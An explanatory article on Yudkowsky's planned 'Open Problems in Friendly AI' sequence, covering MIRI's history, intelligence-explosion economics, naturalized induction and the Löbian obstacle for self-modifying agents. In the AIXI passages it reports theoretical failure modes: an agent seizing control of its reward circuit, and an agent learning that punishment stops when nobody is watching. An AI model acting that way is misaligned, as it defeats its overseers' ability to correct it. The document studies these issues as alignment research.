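# Open Problems in Friendly AI: Yudkowsky's planned LessWrong sequence

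## What was the planned sequence, and why was it wanted?

"Open Problems in Friendly AI" was a series of articles that Eliezer Yudkowsky planned to write in 2012 for LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, decision theory and catastrophic risk. The articles were meant to explain which technical problems researchers still had to solve before anyone could safely build a very capable artificial intelligence. The series never came out as planned, though two numbered papers followed in 2013 and other people wrote up some of the remaining problems.

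Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" to mean benevolent and set out to describe the design features that would make an AI benevolent. MIRI (2013) later defined Friendly AI more briefly as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". The word "stably" matters because an AI that can rewrite its own program might become far more capable than its designers, and its good goals would have to survive every rewrite.

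Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in early 2013. Most of the pressure for the series came from Luke Muehlhauser, who joined the institute as an intern in April 2011 and was its executive director by December.

### From an intern's proposal to a conference talk

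One of Muehlhauser's first suggestions as an intern was a technical document called *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. People who became convinced that the subject mattered tended to ask right away what the research agenda was, and the institute had nothing to give them.

In *Open Problems*, a LessWrong post he wrote while also writing a series on metaethics, Muehlhauser argued for such a list by citing precedents. Einstein's 1905 papers dealt with three puzzles he had met in a book by Henri Poincaré, and mathematicians solved about half of David Hilbert's 23 published problems during the twentieth century. In Friendly AI, by contrast, even people able to contribute often had no clear picture of what the problems were or how they fitted together. Muehlhauser wanted somebody to define each problem fairly precisely, relate it to the others, point to existing research and suggest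 where to go next. The precedents make the project look a little better than it was, because Hilbert was writing for a mature discipline with shared standards of proof, while much of Friendly AI theory had no agreed formulation.

The Singularity Institute soon made the idea official policy. Its August 2011 *Strategic Plan* lists clarifying the open problems as the first item under its first strategy, ahead of recruiting researchers to solve them. The institute also expected Yudkowsky to finish his popular books on rationality before returning to Friendly AI research.

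Yudkowsky gave a talk called "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" at the 2011 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. The problems he listed included developing a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, and deriving a person's goals from a realistic model of how that person decides. When Muehlhauser posted the list on LessWrong, a reader objected that economists already studied the second problem in revealed preference theory, which infers what people want from what they choose.

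Muehlhauser then wrote a longer catalogue, "So You Want to Save the World", which the blog post *On AI, Singularity et al* (2012) excerpted on 5 January. He sorted the questions into safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. He also discussed the economists' work, which had recovered preferences only over narrow ranges, such as those needed for one decision-support system. He warned that he had probably stated all of the problems poorly, and a reader found that he had described a different problem under the name "5-and-10 problem". In the actual problem, an agent choosing between $5 and $10 reasons that it always takes the larger sum, so if it took the $5, the $5 would have to be the larger sum, and it therefore takes the $5. Mistakes like Muehlhauser's were a fair argument for having Yudkowsky do the writing.

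### The proposal of mid-2012

Around the beginning of June 2012, Muehlhauser's *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012) gave the idea a budget. He conceded that his own catalogue covered broad categories of questions without explaining the technical agenda. He took as his model for the new document a survey of open problems in universal induction by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter.

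Two of the five problems he listed concern Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the data seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The weight of a string of data $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$ (leaving out any that merely extend another), and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. No computer can carry out the whole sum, but theorists use it as a standard of ideal reasoning. The five problems were these:

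- A second-order logical version of Solomonoff induction. The ordinary rule can entertain only worlds that a program could generate, while hypotheses in second-order logic, a language that can speak of all properties of things as well as of the things, could also describe a world containing a machine more powerful than any computer.
- A non-Cartesian version of Solomonoff induction. The ordinary rule places the reasoner outside the world it predicts, so an agent built on it has no proper way to represent the fact that the world could damage its own hardware.
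- Construing utility functions from psychologically realistic models of human decision processes. A utility function scores every outcome with a number, and the problem is to get a defensible scoring out of people whose actual choices are inconsistent.
- Formalizations of value extrapolation. This means stating mathematically what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, as the researcher Paul Christiano had attempted.
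- Microeconomic models of self-improving systems. These would estimate how fast an AI gains ability when it puts its existing ability to work on improving itself.

Muehlhauser added that there were several others. The Löbian obstacle, a difficulty about whether an AI can trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does, is not among the five, although it later became the best-developed problem of the series. The institute's staff had already raised the broader question in an interview that February, telling Karnofsky (2011) that a main question was how to build something that keeps modifying its own code while holding one overall goal.

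Readers disputed two of the entries. One doubted that the second-order version was the right problem. A relevant argument in the LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* starts from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements. A reasoner that moves to a richer logic therefore still cannot express truth in that logic. The comments also included the view that updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance instead of revising its beliefs and then choosing, had dealt with the non-Cartesian problem well enough. If that was right, one of the five was no longer a major open problem when Muehlhauser listed it.

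Yudkowsky would first spend a month writing the sequence for LessWrong. Muehlhauser would then organise a team, which he guessed would be about ten people, to spend several months turning it into a clearer and more thorough academic document. The institute would publish the document, possibly in a journal, though the choice of journal mattered little to Muehlhauser because he expected to email it to people who were already interested. He estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 to pay staff researchers, remote researchers and perhaps outside academics. Muehlhauser thought nobody knew the problems better than Yudkowsky, so the rest of the project had to wait until Yudkowsky, who had other work, could write the sequence.

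### Philosophy problems and math problems

While readers were waiting for the series, Muehlhauser told them that most of its problems were at the philosophy stage. MIRI later explained in its strategy for 2013 that a "philosophy problem" is one so confusing that nobody yet knows how to state it crisply, such as how to extrapolate human values. A "math problem" is one that somebody can already state mathematically, such as the Löbian obstacle. MIRI hoped to turn every philosophy problem into a math problem, as Claude Shannon had done for information and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had done for rational choice.

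The distinction mattered for a list of open problems because a mathematician with the right background can understand a crisp problem quickly and may work on it without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft result within hours after it appeared on the institute's blog. Mathematicians can't pick up a philosophy problem in this way, and writing it up properly is a large part of solving it. Muehlhauser knew this. In his catalogue he quoted the mathematician Richard Bellman, who said that making a verbal problem mathematically precise is itself a major difficulty.

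That makes a single month for the whole sequence look optimistic. Either Yudkowsky would describe most of the problems informally, which would give mathematicians little to work on, or he would have to do new research on each one first. By 2013 the institute had narrowed its promise to Yudkowsky describing "several open math problems", beginning with the Löbian obstacle. Under the institute's own classification, that description excluded value extrapolation, one of the five items from the year before.

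### Was it dangerous to publish the list?

Some of the knowledge needed to build a Friendly AI would also help in building any other kind. In the February 2011 interview, the institute's staff said that publishing such knowledge could work directly against their mission of seeing a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted this judgment. He thought that a group with unique insights should be able to publish or sell innovations in benign areas such as speech recognition, and would gain credibility by doing so.

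A reader of *Open Problems* raised the opposite worry. If the aim was to list the questions whose answers would let someone build a Friendly AI, the reader wrote, the Manhattan Project would never have published the equivalent for a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he planned to publish only problem definitions that decreased existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. When the reader asked for more, he admitted that he had no more substantive answer yet and said he knew of no change in strategy.

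He gave a fuller answer by December, in Muehlhauser's *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011). He said a textbook on Friendly AI should leave out how to build highly dangerous systems, for the same reason that nobody would want a scientist to publish instructions for making an airborne virus that could kill hundreds of millions of people. In the mid-2012 proposal he went further, writing that "much of the technical research agenda" should stay secret, though part of it was safe to explain to a broad research community.

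The virus comparison is a good argument for withholding some problems, but it is not much help in deciding which ones. A virus recipe is already dangerous, whereas an open problem becomes dangerous only if someone solves it and the solution helps people build unsafe systems. One commenter on the problem catalogue made this point about ideal approximations to Bayesian reasoning, which would presumably help any AI, and another participant agreed that several of the architecture problems had the same drawback. By that test, the two Solomonoff items on the public list do not look obviously safer than whatever Muehlhauser was holding back, although an ideal that no computer can run is a long way from a working system. He did not offer a rule in any of these exchanges for deciding which problems to publish and which to withhold.

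### The dispute over rigour

Secrecy also made it harder to answer the other complaint of the time, that the institute had little technical work to show. For the December 2011 session, a LessWrong user called quartz asked how the institute would address its "perceived and actual lack of rigor", and hoped to see, within 15 years, a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI worth shelving beside the standard works of computer science. Muehlhauser first answered that journals took four months to two years to publish, and that blog posts and working papers got ideas out faster. He estimated that the conceptual work was already done for 30 to 40 papers that no one had yet written up.

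Another user, bryjnar, thought this missed the point, and asked where the progress was if the institute existed to solve the most important problems in mathematics and computer science. Bryjnar considered Yudkowsky's draft paper on decision theory a step in the right direction but wanted much more work like it. Muehlhauser agreed that outsiders would keep seeing a lack of rigour until the institute released credible documents. He thought *Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence* was the only paper he had named as in progress that could count as significant research progress.

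The replies connected the two disputes. XiXiDu predicted that the institute would regard most of its progress as too dangerous to release. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying that researchers could do quite a lot in the open and that otherwise he would not be trying to write the document. But bryjnar saw a dilemma, because the institute needed people to take it seriously while it withheld the evidence that might persuade them. Outsiders could not tell whether it had secret results or no results. Someone in the thread suggested that the institute could show rigour on the subjects it considered safe and let readers judge the rest of its work by that. This was probably the best argument anyone made for the series, but it depended on the series being published.

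The pressure increased on 11 May 2012, when Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute to donors. The institute seemed to him to publish little per person. Its core staff seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky on popular books. A follow-up post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, opened this part of the critique for separate discussion. One commenter complained of having seen almost no actual science on the forum. Another, who had often heard there that donating was a good idea, found Karnofsky persuasive.

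In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser called the objections generally either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or wrong for reasons the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing. In his full answer of 10 July, *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he admitted that the institute's arguments were often vague. He also listed a few projects that it could probably carry out better than the Future of Humanity Institute, its larger academic ally at Oxford. One was writing *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, because Yudkowsky had spent far more time than anyone else on the mathematical side of the subject.

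The institute made the plan public in its July 2012 newsletter, announcing that Yudkowsky would return to AI research "after a long hiatus" spent on building a movement, and that his rationality books would wait. In the same newsletter it publicized a fundraising drive, for which it had secured $150,000 in matching funds. Shortly before August, Muehlhauser went through the 2011 strategic plan item by item on LessWrong. He wrote that supporters were understandably anxious to see a shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, and that they should begin seeing Yudkowsky's sequence "late in August". In late September a reader quoted that line to him and asked whether anyone was still working on the sequence.

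## What was published, and in what form?

The sequence Yudkowsky started in late 2012 was a course in epistemology, the study of knowledge and truth, meant to prepare readers for the open problems. By March 2014 he and others had also publicly described five separate problems. Yudkowsky numbered two of these descriptions as OPFAIs, short for "open problems in Friendly AI". His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was OPFAI #1, and *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which he wrote with Marcello Herreshoff, was OPFAI #2. Alex Altair, then a MIRI researcher, wrote a paper on decision theory. Patrick LaVictoire and several co-authors wrote one on cooperation, and Rob Bensinger explained the problem of naturalized induction in a series of posts.

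| Date | Work | Author | Length and form | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From late 2012 | *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners* | Yudkowsky | 16 LessWrong posts | none |
| April 2013 | *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* | Altair | Paper | none |
| April 2013 | *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* | Yudkowsky | Technical report, about 40,000 words | 1 |
| June 2013 | *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | Draft paper, about 20,000 words | 2 |
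| 2013 | *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* | LaVictoire and co-authors | Paper | none |
| December 2013 to March 2014 | Posts on naturalized induction | Bensinger | 5 LessWrong posts | none |

### A course in epistemology first

*Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 For Beginners*, an index of the sequence by Pace, Miller and lukeprog, lists sixteen posts under the headings of truth, causality, logic and "mixed reference". Yudkowsky opened with an experiment on young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket, and while she is away Anne moves it to a box. Children under four expect Sally to look in the box, because they do not yet separate where the marble is from where Sally believes it is. Yudkowsky built a correspondence theory of truth on this distinction, in which a belief is true if the world is the way the belief represents it.

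He then asked whether an AI with nobody to argue with would have any use for the idea of truth. It could correct a particular belief without that idea, for example if it expected daylight and its camera showed night. But it would need the general idea to work out which ways of forming beliefs tend to produce accurate ones, and an AI that redesigns its own reasoning has to do this.

The logic posts cover proofs and models. A model is a mathematical structure in which a given set of axioms holds. The usual first-order axioms for arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers, but also for stranger structures with extra "numbers" in them, and Yudkowsky used this to explain why someone might want second-order logic. When the tiling paper came out, he told readers that the posts on truth and on models would make three of its sections easier to follow. None of the course's sixteen titles refers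 to an open problem, though readers had been waiting for the open problems since August.

### OPFAI #1: does self-improvement feed itself?

OPFAI #1 covered the last item on Muehlhauser's 2012 list, economic models of self-improving systems. Yudkowsky explained in *New report*, his LessWrong announcement, that he had first planned the topic as a sequence within *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, but that further work had compressed the material so much that he could no longer easily break it into posts. The report was still long, at 40,000 words, but more compact than his earlier blog debate on the subject with the economist Robin Hanson.

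The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky wanted to know how strong this feedback would be. He used "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean the extra ability a system gets by using its existing ability to obtain more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms, and then using the gain in the same way. He borrowed the symbol $k$ from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

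An invented example, not one of Yudkowsky's, shows how much turns on this. Suppose an AI with an ability of 100 points receives an improvement worth 10 points, and that each point gained lets it find $k$ more points in the next round. After $n$ gains it has added

$$10\,(1+k+k^2+\dots+k^{n-1})=10\cdot\frac{1-k^n}{1-k}$$

points. If $k=0.5$, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the AI never gets beyond 120. If $k=1.2$, they are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and it reaches about 360 after ten gains and 1,967 after twenty. Nothing guarantees that $k$ stays constant, of course, and much of the dispute is about whether it falls as the easy improvements run out.

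The time each round takes matters too. In the first artificial chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same $k$, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve by rewriting its software improves much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

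Yudkowsky described three outcomes. In a "fizzle", $k$ is well below 1, because most searches get exponentially harder and extra work $w$ yields only about $\log(w)$ in improvement. In a "combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "explosion", which he thought likely, $k$ is far above 1 over short rounds. An early reader pointed out that his formula for the fizzle, a sum of repeated logarithms, eventually required the logarithm of a negative number, and the September 2013 version has a different formula.

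His main evidence against the fizzle was human evolution. Hominids took about 3.2 million years to evolve from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to become modern humans. If each step up in intelligence had required exponentially more selection than the last, the later step should have taken far longer.

Yudkowsky drew a subtler argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If more thinking would do little for survival, or more neurons would add little thinking, selection should favour using less energy, and brains should shrink as their algorithms improve. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper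 to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

Yudkowsky "folded in" the curve to extend the argument from hominids to AI. Natural selection improved brains from outside at a roughly steady pressure, whereas a self-improving AI would apply more pressure as it became more able. If steady pressure was enough to produce steady gains, growing pressure should produce accelerating gains, unless the AI is too weak to get started.

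The argument counts against any theory on which intelligence always needs exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about the size of $k$, and Yudkowsky conceded that he could infer very little quantitatively from the growth in brain size. He also considered whether selection for intelligence had intensified over time, which would have hidden falling returns. He replied that evolution cannot speed up much when one useful mutation depends on others already being common, and that human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. That reply is reasonable for evolution, but the difficulty of improving an AI may follow a different curve. Yudkowsky thought the curves for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers were "almost certainly different".

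Yudkowsky wanted economists to replace such informal arguments with models, in three steps:

1. Write each person's position as growth curves, meaning functions from investment to output, and state which curves the historical record is supposed to rule out.
2. Put several positions into one common model, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
3. Build a range of curves broad enough to include something close to the truth, give simpler curves more weight, update on history, and calculate probabilities for what an AI would do.

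Yudkowsky estimated that the whole project would take at least a PhD thesis, and he expected only a few crude yes-or-no answers from it. By MIRI's own distinction, OPFAI #1 was therefore still largely a philosophy problem, with a plan for turning it into a math problem. One reader thought most of it read like a blog post, while another believed a competent technical writer could make it fit for submission within a week. It led to a follow-up study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which MIRI had to commission itself.

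### Naturalized induction: a reasoner inside its own world

Naturalized induction is another name for the non-Cartesian problem from the 2012 list, the problem of how to build a reasoner that treats itself as part of the physical world it is learning about. Bensinger introduced it in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* in December 2013, working from Yudkowsky's notes.

The standard example of a reasoner that fails at this is AIXI, an ideal agent defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction to predict what it will observe and then picks the action with the highest expected reward. At step $t$ its action is

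$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $e$ is an input, made up of an observation and a reward $r$, and $m$ is the last step AIXI plans for. The final sum runs over programs $q$ that, given AIXI's actions, would print those inputs when run on a universal computer $U$. Shorter programs get more weight, as before.

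This formula treats AIXI as separate from the world it models. Every hypothesis $q$ is a machine that takes in actions and gives back inputs, so the world can affect AIXI only through its senses. The maxima up to $a_m$ also represent AIXI as still choosing the best action at every step, whatever happens to its hardware. AIXI cannot include a full description of itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable programs and AIXI is not computable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, is also too large to fit among its own hypotheses.

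Yudkowsky called the result the anvil problem. An AIXI that has learned to experiment might drop an anvil on its own computer to find out what it would observe next, because it cannot consider the possibility that it would never observe anything again. Bensinger argued that adding programs that halt to its hypotheses would not help. Until the anvil lands, a program that halts at that point predicts the same data as one that continues, but the halting program is longer. If the halt instruction takes 20 extra bits, it cuts the program's weight by a factor of about a million. AIXI also could not learn from the mistake afterward.

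Bensinger named two related defects in AIXI. It maximises a reward signal that it receives as an input, so it would do best by seizing control of the reward circuit. None of its hypotheses allows a change to its hardware to alter how it chooses, so it also has no good reason to upgrade itself. He compared this design to Descartes' separation of mind and matter. His *Bridge Collapse* (2014) contrasts it with the opposite error in TALE-SPIN, a 1976 story-writing program. TALE-SPIN treated falling as gravity carrying a character somewhere, and it wrote that gravity drowned because gravity had no friends to rescue it from a river. Bensinger wanted an AI that keeps its data and hypotheses separate but can still represent both as physical processes.

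That requires what he called bridge hypotheses, which link the reasoner's experiences to states of the physical world. He illustrated them with Cai, an imaginary agent that lives in a grid of black, white and grey tiles but perceives cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai can explain the colours it has seen in two ways:

- A simple bridge with complicated physics. Black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, while the tiles change by several rules with exceptions.
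- A complicated bridge with simple physics. Grey tiles to the north look cyan instead of magenta, and the only physical rule is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap.

Both fit Cai's data so far, but they predict different colours next. A reasoner therefore needs some way to weigh complexity in the bridge against complexity in the physics. If Cai penalises complex bridges too little, it could decide that the universe is a single apricot with an elaborate bridge from each atom to an experience. If it penalises them too much, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations. Programmers cannot fix the correct bridge in advance, because they are not certain what it is and the AI's hardware may change.

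In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), Bensinger admitted that these hypotheses were awkward. But an agent needs something that brings in new information and something that the information updates, and he could not see how to connect the two without a bridge. The only possible exception he knew of was updateless decision theory, which readers had proposed as a solution in 2012, but he said he did not understand it well enough to judge. Even if it removes the need for bridges, it does not settle which universes an agent should consider likely, or how the agent would locate itself in one of them.

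Commenters criticized the case against AIXI more directly. Under *Bridge Collapse*, V_V objected that Bensinger had conflated two problems. The first, learning safely when one mistake can be fatal, is hard for any agent, and AIXI's theorists had knowingly set it aside. The second, planning for changes to oneself, looked easier to V_V, who thought a computable variant of AIXI could represent itself as part of its environment.

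Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) is a dialogue in which an imaginary defender of AIXI proposes a series of repairs. Bensinger answers that sensors on AIXI's transistors would let it predict their states, but its formula would still assume that its future choices come from intact memories. Punishing it as it approaches a cliff would teach it what its trainers consider dangerous, rather than what is dangerous. It might also learn that the punishments stop when nobody is near the punishment button. Deleting every hypothesis in which rewards continue after death would require a formula that can recognise approaching death from AIXI's inputs alone.

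Three AIXI researchers commented anonymously on a draft. Probably the best objection came in the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, where a reader imagined AIXI running on several linked machines in different places. It could learn that whenever one machine is destroyed, it can no longer see or act there. It might then expect to lose all sight and control if the last machine were destroyed, and so protect that machine. AIXI would still represent death wrongly, as an endless run of empty inputs, but it could behave quite sensibly. Bensinger's posts make a stronger case that AIXI misrepresents its own death than that this would always make it reckless.

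Bensinger told readers that his last couple of posts would deal with how to formalise the idea of a "world" for such an AI. The collected sequence has only his five posts, then refers readers to a further piece by Nate Soares from January 2015. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal theory of naturalized induction, and Kosoy explained it in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP in 2022. The theory replaces the reasoner's single probability distribution with a set of distributions, which lets an agent be more deeply uncertain about what its own program will do.

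### Two papers or four descriptions?

In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser counted the year's output differently from Yudkowsky. He moved OPFAI #1 to "strategy research", which deals with how the future is likely to go and what people can do about it. He counted four written descriptions of open problems: Altair's paper, the tiling paper (the only one Yudkowsky also counted), the paper on robust cooperation and the first of Bensinger's posts.

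Altair wrote about a family of puzzles based on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a very reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you not to take a second box, which contains $1,000. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, yet people who take both usually end up with just $1,000. The open problem is to find a decision algorithm that can represent its own choice as the result of a deterministic process, which a predictor might also work out. LessWrong posts and a 117-page technical report had already covered this, but Muehlhauser considered Altair's version shorter and more formal.

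Muehlhauser was probably right about OPFAI #1. Yudkowsky hoped that people could work on it without any expertise in Friendly AI. But Muehlhauser had put the same topic on his own list of open problems in 2012. He also believed that Yudkowsky's research programme broke down into dozens of such problems, some of which Yudkowsky had yet to write up. The total of four is a generous count, since it includes papers that nobody had numbered as part of the series.

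Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI appears to have announced an OPFAI #3. Naturalized induction was the obvious candidate, and Bensinger introduced it as an OPFAI but did not number it.

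## What is the Löbian obstacle, and how much of it did the tiling paper remove?

The Löbian obstacle is a difficulty for any AI that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is good. Such an AI cannot generally approve a successor that relies on proofs in the same formal system, even when the successor has the same goals. In OPFAI #2, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described two partial solutions for agents that reason by logic. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities or have limited computing power.

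The tiling paper calls an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building agents with the same kind of rule and the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the LessWrong announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained that he used proofs because an AI may rewrite itself very many times, and even a small independent risk of disaster at each rewrite would add up. Benja Fallenstein, a mathematician who attended MIRI's workshops, gave Muehlhauser a numerical example in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). For a 99% chance of success over a billion or so rewrites, a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough. Testing on sample problems cannot give that much confidence, whereas a proof is as reliable as its axioms however many steps it has.

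### How the obstacle arises

Let $T$ be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let $\Box\varphi$ mean "$T$ proves $\varphi$". The toy agent has a goal $G$ and takes an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that the action leads to the goal, written $b\to G$.

Now suppose this agent, the parent, is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. If the parent could list everything the successor would ever do, it could check each action separately. But a successor worth building will find actions that the parent could not have found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required the parent to reason about the successor in general terms, which they called the Vingean principle. The general argument looks easy:

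1. If the successor takes action $b$, then $T$ proves $b\to G$, because that is the successor's rule.
2. If $T$ proves $b\to G$, then $b$ really does lead to $G$.
3. So whatever the successor does will lead to $G$.

The parent can get step 1 by reading the successor's program. Step 2 is the sentence $\Box(b\to G)\to(b\to G)$, and the parent has to prove it inside $T$. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this impossible in any useful case:

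$$\text{if } T\vdash \Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if I prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for sentences $\varphi$ that it already proves. The proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself, built so that $T$ proves

$$\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box\psi\to\varphi).$$

If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves $\Box\psi$, since it can verify the proof, and from these it proves $\varphi$. This argument can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, then it proves $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ proves $\psi$, hence $\Box\psi$, and hence $\varphi$.

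Substituting $b\to G$ for $\varphi$ gives the obstacle. If the parent could prove step 2 for every action, $T$ would prove that every action leads to the goal, including switching the machine off or handing it to somebody with opposite aims. If $T$ proved the analogue of step 2 for every sentence, it would also prove $0=1$.

A parent can still trust a child that reasons in a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be Peano arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus every sentence of the form "if $T_0$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", and let $T_2$ extend $T_1$ in the same way. A grandparent that reasons in $T_2$ can complete step 2 for a child that reasons in $T_1$, and that child can do the same for a grandchild that reasons in $T_0$. The grandchild cannot approve another successor that reasons in $T_0$, so the line ends there. Starting from $T_{100}$ would only postpone this for 100 generations, and each generation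 would be able to prove less than its parent, even though the AI is supposed to be improving.

### The infinite waterfall and parametric polymorphism

One way round the obstacle is the "infinite waterfall", an endless sequence of theories $W_0, W_1, W_2,\dots$ in which each theory proves that the next can be trusted. The construction uses a condition $c(n)$ that a computer can check for any single number $n$ but that the theories cannot prove for all numbers at once, such as "none of the first $n$ possible proofs is a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory". Each $W_n$ is arithmetic plus the assumption that if $c(n)$ holds, everything $W_{n+1}$ proves is true. Because $W_n$ can check $c(n)$, an agent using $W_n$ can approve a successor using $W_{n+1}$.

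The drawback is that the theories prove something false. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that this happens in every endless sequence of this kind. In the example, each $W_n$ proves that $c$ fails for some number, and therefore that set theory is inconsistent. This can affect what the agents do. Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button, at any time. The parent can prove that its successor will achieve the goal, so its rule lets it leave the button alone. The successor can prove the same about its own successor, and so on, so they might all leave the button unpressed. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

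"Parametric polymorphism" lets every generation use the same theory. The theory $T_\kappa$ contains a whole number $\kappa$ whose value it leaves open, and it has the rule

$$\kappa>0\ \wedge\ \Box_\kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)\ \to\ \varphi(\kappa-1).$$

Here $\Box_\kappa$ means "$T_\kappa$ proves". So a parent can use what its successor proves about $\kappa$, but only after lowering $\kappa$ by one. Suppose the goal is to avoid disaster through the next $\kappa$ days. Tomorrow the successor will act only if it can prove that the action is safe through the following $\kappa$ days. From this, the parent can conclude today only that the action will be safe through $\kappa-1$ days after tomorrow. If today is also safe, this gives safety through $\kappa$ days from today, which the parent had to prove. Since $\kappa$ can be any whole number, the argument covers any finite period, and the agents can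 go on approving successors indefinitely.

$T_\kappa$ doesn't have the waterfall's defect. The rule has no effect if $\kappa$ is 0, and for each higher value it relies only on the value below, so everything $T_\kappa$ proves is true whichever number $\kappa$ stands for. However, the agent can no longer state without qualification that its successor's proofs are correct. Its goal must still follow when $\kappa$ is replaced by $\kappa-1$, and many goals don't. For example, a parent that wants a button pressed eventually can prove that its successor will press it if $\kappa>0$, but $T_\kappa$ cannot prove that $\kappa>0$. The parent would have to press the button itself, even if a perfectly reliable successor were available.

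Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledged in their abstract that their two methods only partially addressed "the underlying puzzles of rational coherence".

### What remained open

The paper extended the logical agents to deterministic worlds that they only partly know. It also had what the abstract calls "a very crude extension" to probabilities and expected utility. Probabilities are harder to handle because a proof stays valid when you learn more, while a probability judgment may not. A rewrite that looks 95% likely to be safe on the test results could look 20% likely to be safe after you learn one more fact. A logical agent can have one component that suggests an action along with a proof, and another that only checks the proof. With probabilities, the first component could make a bad action look good by choosing which evidence to pass on.

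Agents with limited computing power were a further problem, because they can't compare all possible successors to find the best. Accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a rule, because it allows a poor one when a better one is easy to find. Yudkowsky also considered the criterion used by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", which rewrites itself when it can prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. He thought that criterion was underspecified.

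*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a June 2013 draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, made some progress on the probabilistic side. They got round Tarski's theorem by replacing truth with a probability $P$, and proved that some consistent assignment satisfies

$$a<P(\varphi)<b\ \Rightarrow\ P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$, where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the sentence's name inside the language. A reasoner of this kind knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, though not exactly. The proof gives no way to compute them.

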